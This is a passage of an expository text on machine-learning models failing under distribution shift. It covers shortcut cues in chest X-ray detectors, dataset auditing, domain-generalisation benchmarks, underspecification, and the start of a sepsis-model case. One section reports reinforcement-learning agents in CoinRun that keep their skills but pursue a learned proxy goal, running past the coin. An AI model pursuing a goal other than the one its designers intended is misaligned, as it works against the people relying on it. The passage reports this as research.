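Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the effect of a shortcut on a much larger scale. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. These are the AUROCs:

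| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Internal results were significantly better than external ones in three of the five comparisons. Each network trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital, but not in Indiana. The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on its own held-out test and 0.815 in Indiana.

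The pooled AUROC of 0.931 is misleading. Within each hospital, the jointly trained network ranked patients about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's data, so it had not become better at recognising pneumonia. Its advantage came from comparisons between hospitals. The hospitals' sizes and pneumonia rates imply that nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those pairs right without using the images. Zech and colleagues tried this rule, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.861.

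A network can apply the rule only if it can tell where an image came from. The researchers trained one to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%). One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

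A network may be able to recognise a hospital without using that information to detect pneumonia. To test whether a detector uses it, the researchers assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each large hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on the internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing those rates gave 0.849 internally and 0.683 in Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the more the internal test overstated how well the network would perform elsewhere.

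The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the external figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and the intervals for the five training groups overlap in Indiana. Differences between the hospitals other than prevalence could account for part of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on inpatients, all the Indiana images came from outpatients, and the labelling software at Mount Sinai counted pneumonia more liberally. These differences are less likely to explain the pattern across the five groups, which differed only in how the cases were divided.

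Training and using a detector at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network identified without error whether a portable image came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. The pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. They had also shrunk every image to 224 × 224 pixels. This common practice removes some signs of disease and, they warn, can increase reliance on other cues.

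Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so testing there doesn't expose them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many of the NIH images labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a tube. A network that detects tubes could score well wherever doctors follow the same practice. But in an emergency department, it might miss a lung that has just collapsed, because nobody has inserted a tube yet. Zech and colleagues therefore want tests to cover several hospitals and to reproduce the clinical situation in which doctors will use the network.

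### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

Shortcuts also affect agents, which choose a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. Engineers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training makes those that led to a numerical reward more likely.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so memorising a few routes is not enough. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places the agent could reach, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the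 end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. Under their formal definition, an agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new setting and pursuing some goal explains its movements better than a fixed policy without one. In a test on a small grid, an agent that reliably walked to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments. Distinguishing the two failures is still useful because an agent that keeps its skills can do more damage pursuing the wrong goal than one that gets stuck.

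The reward in CoinRun was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. The coin's position also added no information, unlike the scanner in the X-ray example, since an agent that went for the coin would have earned every point in training too. The training levels therefore left open whether the goal was to reach the coin or to go right, which is a case of underspecification, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitute goals that depend on simpler features or that the agent can achieve more often.

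The agent's two parts learned different substitutes. One part chooses the moves, and the other, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

Other games led to similar errors. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, only opening chests earned points, and each chest required a key. After training with twice as many chests as keys, the agent kept collecting keys when there were twice as many keys as chests, even though half of them were now useless.

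More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agent pursued it far more often in the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last 20% of each training level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in a level. In the maze, the agent needed more variety and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, ACE, without moving the coin in the original training levels. The agent kept learning on the changed levels, without any information about rewards there. This requires access to the target setting and someone who knows that it has changed.

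### Auditing the data

The researchers could move the coin because they already suspected its position. A hospital with an archive of X-rays first has to work out which of many cues might be shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for doing this by examining the dataset before anyone trains the final model. The method gives two scores to every recorded attribute A, such as a patient's age or the year of the image.

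Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the answer:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data, for example, the uncertainty about pneumonia is 0.48 bits. Knowing the hospital reduces this to 0.32 bits, so the hospital alone removes about a third of the uncertainty. (G-AUDIT also adjusts its scores for chance, so they are not directly comparable with these figures.)

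Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. If the disease itself changes the image, the auditors train a separate network for each diagnosis so that a network can't guess that an image came from Mount Sinai by recognising pneumonia. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both detectability and its relationship to the answer, because a model can't use information missing from its input and gains nothing from information unrelated to the answer.

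Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, which a network had to classify as malignant or benign. The most suspicious attributes were the year of the image and its original height and width, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of 0.86 to 0.89. The patient's age had a utility of 0.035, but the network could barely recover it from the picture (0.11). Skin colour was easier to recover (0.42) but had no utility. Height and width can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture, though they seem irrelevant to cancer. The network could still detect the original dimensions even though the auditors had resized every image to the same size.

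These scores don't measure how much accuracy a model could lose, so the researchers inserted an artificial mark into the images, made it as informative as the real attribute, and trained a model on them. The model's AUROC was about 0.2 lower on images where the mark always indicated the wrong answer than on images where it kept its original association. This is roughly a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and moving a model to a new setting rarely reverses an association completely.

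The method also works on other kinds of data. When the task was to predict death from the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, a missing temperature reading was among the most detectable attributes. In two of three tasks that involved recognising stigmatising language in doctors' notes, the clinical specialty was more informative about the answer than the patient's race or sex, and an audit limited to race and sex would have missed this.

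G-AUDIT identifies risky cues in a dataset but does not show that a particular model uses them. A legitimate sign of disease can also score highly, so somebody with medical knowledge has to judge which cues are legitimate. In *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, researchers planted artefacts in medical images and trained hundreds of models. The screening reliably found even nearly imperceptible artefacts. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and the method can score only recorded attributes. It would miss surgical ink, for example, if the dataset had no column for it.

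### Training against a shortcut

A team that finds a shortcut can sometimes remove it by choosing its data differently, as Zech and colleagues did when they equalised the pneumonia rates, but this usually means discarding images. Several training methods are designed to achieve the same result without changing the dataset.

Invariant risk minimisation uses data from several settings to look for features for which the same final classifier is best in every setting. Suppose the use of a portable scanner is strong evidence of pneumonia at one hospital and no evidence at another. The best weight for that cue is then large at one and zero at the other, so the method should drop it, but it can keep a lung shadow that means the same at both. If both hospitals reserve the scanner for their sickest patients, however, the cue appears invariant and the method keeps it. The method could keep a chest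 tube as a sign of a collapsed lung for the same reason.

A related approach removes a single named cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to make predictions that do not depend on whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. On images from an outside hospital, it outperformed a standard network and earlier methods for the same problem. This result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' proof that making two settings look alike can increase the error, because the pneumonia team tried to remove only one difference between hospitals, which it had reason to consider irrelevant to the diagnosis.

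Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors. Suppose 900 X-rays follow the usual pattern, in which a chest tube accompanies a collapsed lung, and 100 do not. A network that relies on tubes might be wrong on 2% of the 900 and 30% of the 100, for an average error of 4.8%. A second network might be wrong on 6% and 10%, for an average of 6.4%. Ordinary training favours the first network because its average error is lower, while group DRO favours the second because its error on the worst group is 10% rather than 30%. To use group DRO, the team has to know which group each image belongs to and have some images that break the pattern.

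A team can also retrain only the last layer of a network, which combines the features that the earlier layers compute. The team keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits a new last layer to a smaller set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. This takes little computation, and it can work if the network has learned the real signs of disease but gives them too little weight. However, it does not remove the shortcut from the earlier layers. Drenkow and colleagues replaced the last layer of a trained skin-lesion network to see what information the earlier layers contained. The new layer could identify the year of an image with an F₁ score of 0.98, so a later round of training on unbalanced data could use the year again.

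### How well the special methods work

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight such methods under equal conditions with plain training on data pooled from different settings. Their test suite, DomainBed, contained seven image collections, each divided into several settings, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects. They trained networks on all the settings but one and tested them on the one left out. They tried 20 random choices of tuning values, such as the learning rate, for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

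Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy in the unseen settings. The best special method averaged 67.2%, invariant risk minimisation 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average, regardless of how the researchers chose the tuning values. Plain training also beat the best published results on the four collections they compared, such as 67.5% against 65.5% on one collection of everyday objects. The researchers attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. Some earlier claims of progress may therefore have rested on weak baselines.

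*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds did not reproduce its published results, because they produced different tuning values. This is another reason to give little weight to differences of a few tenths of a point. The comparison also used networks small by current standards. Piratla's review notes impressive robustness gains from much larger models and datasets, but says the reasons are not yet understood.

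DomainBed is also a weak test of protection against shortcuts, because in six of its seven collections the settings differ in how the images look but probably not in how an image relates to its answer. In the seventh, a collection of coloured handwritten digits, that relation changes between settings. When the researchers chose tuning values by held-out accuracy in the training settings, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% on these digits and plain training 52.0%. When they chose by accuracy in the target setting, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could learn a more robust rule, but choosing by held-out accuracy did not find the tuning values that produced it, because a model loses accuracy in the training settings when it drops a shortcut that works there.

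Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its tuning values, and that each method depends on an untestable assumption about what stays the same between settings. They also doubt that the benchmark problem is realistic, because someone who needed to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few.

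## Why do models with equal test scores behave differently elsewhere?

The CoinRun training levels did not determine which goal the agent would learn, and training data can likewise fail to determine how a classifier behaves. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about equally good held-out results. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and finding the value of x requires a second equation.

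Underspecification is harmful only if those models behave differently in the target setting. Engineers then can't use the held-out test to choose a good one, and the model they get depends on seemingly unimportant details. One such detail is the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

Shortcuts are a different problem from underspecification. In the earlier X-ray example, a detector that ignored the scanner scored ten percentage points lower on the held-out test, so training favoured the worse rule. When the training procedure is underspecified, a model that would work in the target setting is among those with the highest test scores, so choosing it doesn't lower the score. Retraining helps distinguish the two cases. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if training rewards the wrong rule, a second model trained in the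 same way should have the same defect. If the two models behave differently, the procedure is underspecified. Both problems can occur together, because models can also differ in how heavily they rely on a shortcut.

### One growth rate, three epidemics

D'Amour and colleagues first show the problem in a forecasting model with only two parameters. The SIR model, a common basis for epidemic forecasts, divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and the rest, who have recovered:

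dS/dt = −β × S × I / N

dI/dt = β × S × I / N − I / D

Here β is the transmission rate, the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, so S / N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β − 1/D) × I. Infections then grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately.

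The table gives three pairs of values that produce the same early growth. The product r = βD is the number of people a single case infects when everyone else is susceptible.

| Transmission rate β | Infectious period D | Early growth β − 1/D | r = βD | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 days | 0.25 a day | 1.5 | 6.3% |
| 0.50 | 4 days | 0.25 a day | 2.0 | 15.3% |
| 0.35 | 10 days | 0.25 a day | 3.5 | 35.6% |

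In a city of a million people with ten initial cases, all three epidemics reach about 330 current infections after two weeks. At their peaks, about 63,000, 153,000 and 356,000 people are infected at once. A health service that planned for the first epidemic and got the third would have nearly six times as many patients as it expected.

The peak figures follow from the two equations. Infections stop rising when dI/dt is zero, which happens when S / N has fallen to 1/r. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dI/dS = −1 + N / (rS). Integrating this from the start of the epidemic, when nearly everyone is susceptible and almost nobody is infected, gives

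I/N = 1 − S/N + (1/r) × ln(S/N)

Substituting 1/r for S/N gives the share infected at the peak:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln r) / r

D'Amour and colleagues generated the data in this exercise from the model's own equations, so the form of the model was correct. They fitted the model to the early infections by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step from an initial guess. Changing only the guess for D led to widely different forecasts that fitted the observed data equally well. More precise early counts would not have helped, because the forecasts all match them. The curves separate once enough people have recovered to slow the spread, but by then a forecast is too late for much of the planning.

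Epidemiologists solve this problem with another kind of data. Studies of patients show how long people remain infectious, and surveys of social contacts help estimate β. For example, if patient studies show that D is 4 days, a growth rate of 0.25 implies that β is 0.5, and only the second row of the table fits.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

A large image network has far too many parameters for anyone to list all the equivalent solutions, so the researchers sampled them by retraining. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

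On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about half a point apart on the original images and 11 points apart on the pixelated ones. The seed mattered less when the researchers altered the brightness instead, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

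A copy's rank on the ordinary test gave little indication of its rank on the altered images. Every correlation between the two had a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Correlations are hard to detect when the ordinary scores barely differ, but an engineer choosing one of the 50 copies would have had no better guide than those scores.

The copies also disagreed on individual images. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions, they averaged 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet two copies gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Some increase in disagreement is unavoidable when accuracy falls, because two wrong answers can differ.

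Pre-training on a much larger image collection raised accuracy, but copies of the same network still differed. The researchers fine-tuned one such network, BiT, 30 times with different seeds and starting values for the new parameters. The copies averaged 86.2% on ImageNet and 55.5% on the pixelated images, where the standard deviation was now 0.8 points. On images with very low contrast, they averaged 46.2% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, more than twice ResNet-50's. But ResNet-50 averaged only 9.1% on those images, which left its copies less room to differ.

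Medical networks showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The team fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 standard test images, by more than the smaller sample could easily explain (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. A clinic using the new camera could therefore get reliable probabilities from one copy and misleading ones from the other, and the original test results would not have shown this difference.

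The evidence from a skin-disease network was weaker. Across ten copies of the network, accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall, but chance could explain most of these differences. The exception was type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick skin-type scale (798 images, p = 0.03), and the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

### Genes, stereotypes and the time of day

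Builders make other arbitrary choices besides the random seed, such as which genetic variants to use in a polygenic risk score. The score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many variants. Because many variants nearly always occur together, builders group them into clusters and use one from each. In the population used to build the score, the choice hardly affects accuracy, even if one variant influences the trait and another merely occurs alongside it.

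D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores to predict the pressure inside the eye, each using different representative variants from the same clusters. They fitted the scores to British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and tested them on other British participants and on a group they labelled "non-British". The scores performed about equally well in the British test, but their performance varied much more in the non-British test. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.135, so a score's rank in the British test accounted for only about 2% of the variation in its rank in the non-British test. A widely used method for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice in the British test and no better in the non-British test.

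Language models with similar test scores differed in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. The researchers trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured how much closer each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Models with a weak gender association were nearly as accurate as models with a strong one, so the task did not require a strong association.

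A hospital model that predicts acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours from patients' electronic records offers a more direct test of whether a model needs to rely on a fragile cue. Its data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors order routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones at other hours for patients who worry them, so the timing of a test is a clue to the patient's risk. But the timing also depends on staffing and ward rounds, which another hospital may organise differently.

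The researchers trained 15 versions, using three types of network and five random seeds for each. When they shifted the recorded times and removed the blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without time stamps did as well on the held-out test as one trained with them, so the dependence on time of day was unnecessary.

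### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

A large comparison of models found that held-out results do predict performance elsewhere for many shifts, although the experiments above suggest that they are a poor guide. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, including modern networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by its resemblance to stored examples. They plotted each model's accuracy in its source setting against its accuracy in a target setting. For many pairs of settings, the points lay close to a single line.

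The line is straight only on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy a is Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1 and 97.7% has a probit of about 2. The scale thus stretches differences near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The relationship is

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + offset

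With a slope of 0.7 and no offset, models that score 90%, 95% and 99% in the source setting would score 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8% in the target setting. All three lose accuracy, but they keep their order and the losses are predictable. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives a maximum error but doesn't predict how far below it a model's error will be.

Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in target results that the line accounts for:

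| Source setting | Target setting | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
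| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise added | 0.44 |

Where the line fit a shift well, changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more source data moved it along the line. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 also stayed on the line, but on the wildlife pictures, pre-trained networks followed a different one. The researchers speculate that pre-training on ImageNet helps networks handle varied camera angles, which is useful for new wildlife cameras but not for satellite images, which are always taken from above.

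Their mathematical explanation uses a task with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs are points in d dimensions, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other, with bell-shaped noise of size σ. A classifier with weights θ chooses the class from the sign of θ·x. Its source accuracy is Φ(z), where

z = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

In the target setting, the centres move to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise grows to γσ. The probit of the new accuracy is

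(α/γ) × z + (β / (γσ)) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, so the last term is close to zero. Every classifier therefore lies close to a line with slope α/γ.

This argument requires the shift to be unrelated to the particular classifier. D'Amour and colleagues analysed the opposite case in a simplified neural network. They compared two networks with indistinguishable source error under a small shift chosen to harm one of them. That network's squared error roughly tripled, while the other's barely changed. The line therefore depends on shifts that affect all the models similarly, and underspecification becomes visible when a shift affects something on which the models differ.

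### Effective robustness

The line also provides a fairer way to judge techniques that are supposed to make models robust. A technique may improve target accuracy only because it improves source accuracy, as a larger training set would have done. Miller and colleagues credit Taori and colleagues with the term "effective robustness" for a model's advantage over the line:

effective robustness = measured target accuracy − target accuracy predicted from source accuracy

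Measured against the line with a slope of 0.7, a model that scores 90% in the source setting and 85% in the target setting has an effective robustness of 3.5 points. A model that scores 95% and 87.5% has an effective robustness of zero, yet it is the better choice for a user because it makes fewer mistakes in both settings. Effective robustness is therefore useful for studying training methods but is a poor criterion for deciding which model to buy.

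Making a model worse can even raise its effective robustness. The model that scores 99% in the source setting and 94.8% in the target setting does so on a task with two equally common answers. Replacing half its answers with coin tosses lowers those scores to 74.5% and 72.4%. The line predicts a target score of 67.8% for such a model, so the coin tosses have produced 4.6 points of effective robustness. Miller and colleagues describe this kind of construction and recommend always reporting both accuracies.

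### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception in their study is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of breast-cancer tissue in which models must decide whether a patch contains a tumour. The target hospital stains and photographs its samples differently. Among models that were 95% accurate in the source setting, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs for each type of model did not remove the variation, so the random seed alone does not explain it. Strongly distorting the training images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

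As the mathematical model predicted, ordinary random noise gave a poor fit because it lacks the correlations found in photographs, where neighbouring parts usually resemble each other. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same correlations as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) built a test set, CIFAR-10-Neg, from correctly labelled, natural images chosen because better models did worse on them. For many standard models, improving from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10 went with a fall of about 20% on CIFAR-10-Neg. Given this selection, the result proves that such cases exist but not that they are common. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found a more ordinary cause in DomainBed's coloured digits, where some training labels were wrong and colour was an unreliable cue. When networks learned the wrong labels perfectly, higher source accuracy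 went with lower target accuracy. Correcting the labels or stopping training earlier restored the positive relationship.

An average over the whole target setting can hide such reversals. Suppose 600 of a hospital's 1,000 patients resemble those at the source hospital and 400 do not. One model is right on 75% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 69% overall. A second model, with a better source score, is right on 95% and 45%, or 75% overall. The second model has the higher average in both settings but is worse for the 400. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such groups. They found groups, sometimes containing more than half of the target examples, in which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy.

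MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average performance there was high. A deliberate search for groups on which a model does badly will find some by chance, but the researchers report that the groups they found are semantically coherent, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. A group as large as 75% of patients would matter to a hospital in any case.

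The choice of benchmarks may also make the linear relation between models' test accuracy and their accuracy elsewhere look more common than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks, probably including most of DomainBed, omit the harmful changes in shortcut cues that they are supposed to test. Good results on such a benchmark are weak evidence that a model will still work where a shortcut cue fails.

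### How both findings can be true

Miller and colleagues compared models with a wide range of source accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same source accuracy. A line that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy can fit the first group well and be useless for choosing within the second. If the target results have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the probit scale, for example, an R² of 0.99 leaves a standard deviation of 0.08 around the line, which is about 1.4 percentage points near 90% accuracy. The line is then a good reason to prefer a model with 95% source accuracy to one with 80%, but not to prefer one with 95.3% to one with 95.0%.

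Recent work fits this reading. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger image classifiers lost less accuracy as image conditions changed, but that their higher source accuracy, not their number of parameters, explained the advantage. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that task performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in the consistency of language models' answers. That figure includes differences between easy and hard tasks. On IMDB, one of the easy tasks, all the models scored between 95% and 97%, but their consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. Consistency also differs from accuracy in a new setting, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

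A better average score does not guarantee that the random seed will matter less. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) trained models with 100 different seeds on each version of a dataset. In image classification, it found no significant relationship between a model's average performance and the range of its results across seeds. In time-series forecasting, models with better average performance had narrower ranges.

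A team can reasonably expect its models' source and target accuracies to follow a line when the target data come from a process much like the source process and the team has already seen such a line for a similar shift with similar models. It should expect a poorer fit when the shift changes something that some models use and others ignore, such as the stain on a tissue sample. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a partial check that needs no correct answers from the target setting. When models' accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also follow one, with nearly the same slope and offset. When the relationship between accuracies is weak, the relationship between agreement rates is weak too. This pattern was observed on benchmarks, and the theorem of Garg and colleagues rules out a guarantee for every kind of shift.

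### Stress tests for each required behaviour

If equally accurate models differ in an important behaviour, the team has to test that behaviour directly. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which compare a model's outputs on specially chosen inputs with an explicit statement of what the model should do. They describe three types, and a hospital could apply all three to a pneumonia detector.

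- **Stratified tests** compare results for different groups. The hospital could calculate sensitivity separately for each ward, age group and scanner.
- **Shifted tests** change the data in a specified way. The hospital could run the detector on images from a scanner that supplied no training data.
- **Contrastive tests** change one thing about an individual input. The hospital could erase the metal marker from an X-ray and check that the probability of pneumonia stays the same.

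The results apply to the specific model the team tested. A new seed can produce a different model from the same data and code, so a team that retrains its detector has to repeat the tests. For the same reason, a researcher who claims that one design is more robust than another needs several training runs of each. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to a statistical method for comparing medical-imaging models, and finds that a credible claim that one model is better then requires a larger margin.

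Engineers can also build a requirement into training, as the kidney researchers did when they removed the time stamps. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) explores this approach for prostate cancer, using doctors' expectations of how a risk model should behave. Averaging many equally accurate models is less reliable, because the average includes the bad ones. D'Amour and colleagues warn that it will not necessarily do better on a stress test than one carefully chosen model. (Disagreement between the models may still be useful as an alarm.)

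Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. The researchers also fine-tuned their five versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested the resulting 100 models on misspellings, negations, numbers and misleading word overlap. Except for pairs of tests designed to probe the same weakness, most results were only weakly correlated. This makes it hard to find a model that meets many requirements at once. For example, if 80% of the models pass each of five tests and the results are independent, only about a third pass all five.

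Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined the same task in later language models, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on a few dozen to 128 examples from one dataset and, at several points during fine-tuning, measured its accuracy on that dataset and on seven others. At each point, they calculated how far the model's accuracy on each of the seven was above or below what its accuracy on the first dataset predicted. They then checked whether these differences were correlated between datasets over the course of fine-tuning. They found no consistent pattern, and the same pair of datasets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. An OPT model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The study covers a single task and no model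 larger than 32 billion parameters, so it does not show how today's largest models would behave.

Stress tests for rare conditions also tend to be small. Only 287 images were available for the unfamiliar retinal camera, so a measured accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If a team tests 50 copies on those images and keeps the best, part of that copy's lead is probably luck, and the team needs new images to measure its accuracy reliably.

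Engineers can write stress tests only for behaviours they have thought of. The kidney researchers knew to change the recorded times because they understood how hospitals order blood tests. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that good results on evaluations are not enough for modern AI models either, because models with equally low training loss may solve the task in different ways. It recommends studying the internal structure a model has learned.

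## How much performance is lost in practice?

Researchers have to measure a reused component in daily use to find out how much performance is lost. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, because one company may sell the same model to hundreds of them, and their records show which patients later fell ill. The loss is the difference between two measurements, so it can mislead if they were made on different kinds of patients or with different definitions of a correct answer.

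### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for managing patients' records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. The first version calculates the score as a sum of facts from the record, such as test results and medicines, with fixed weights. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

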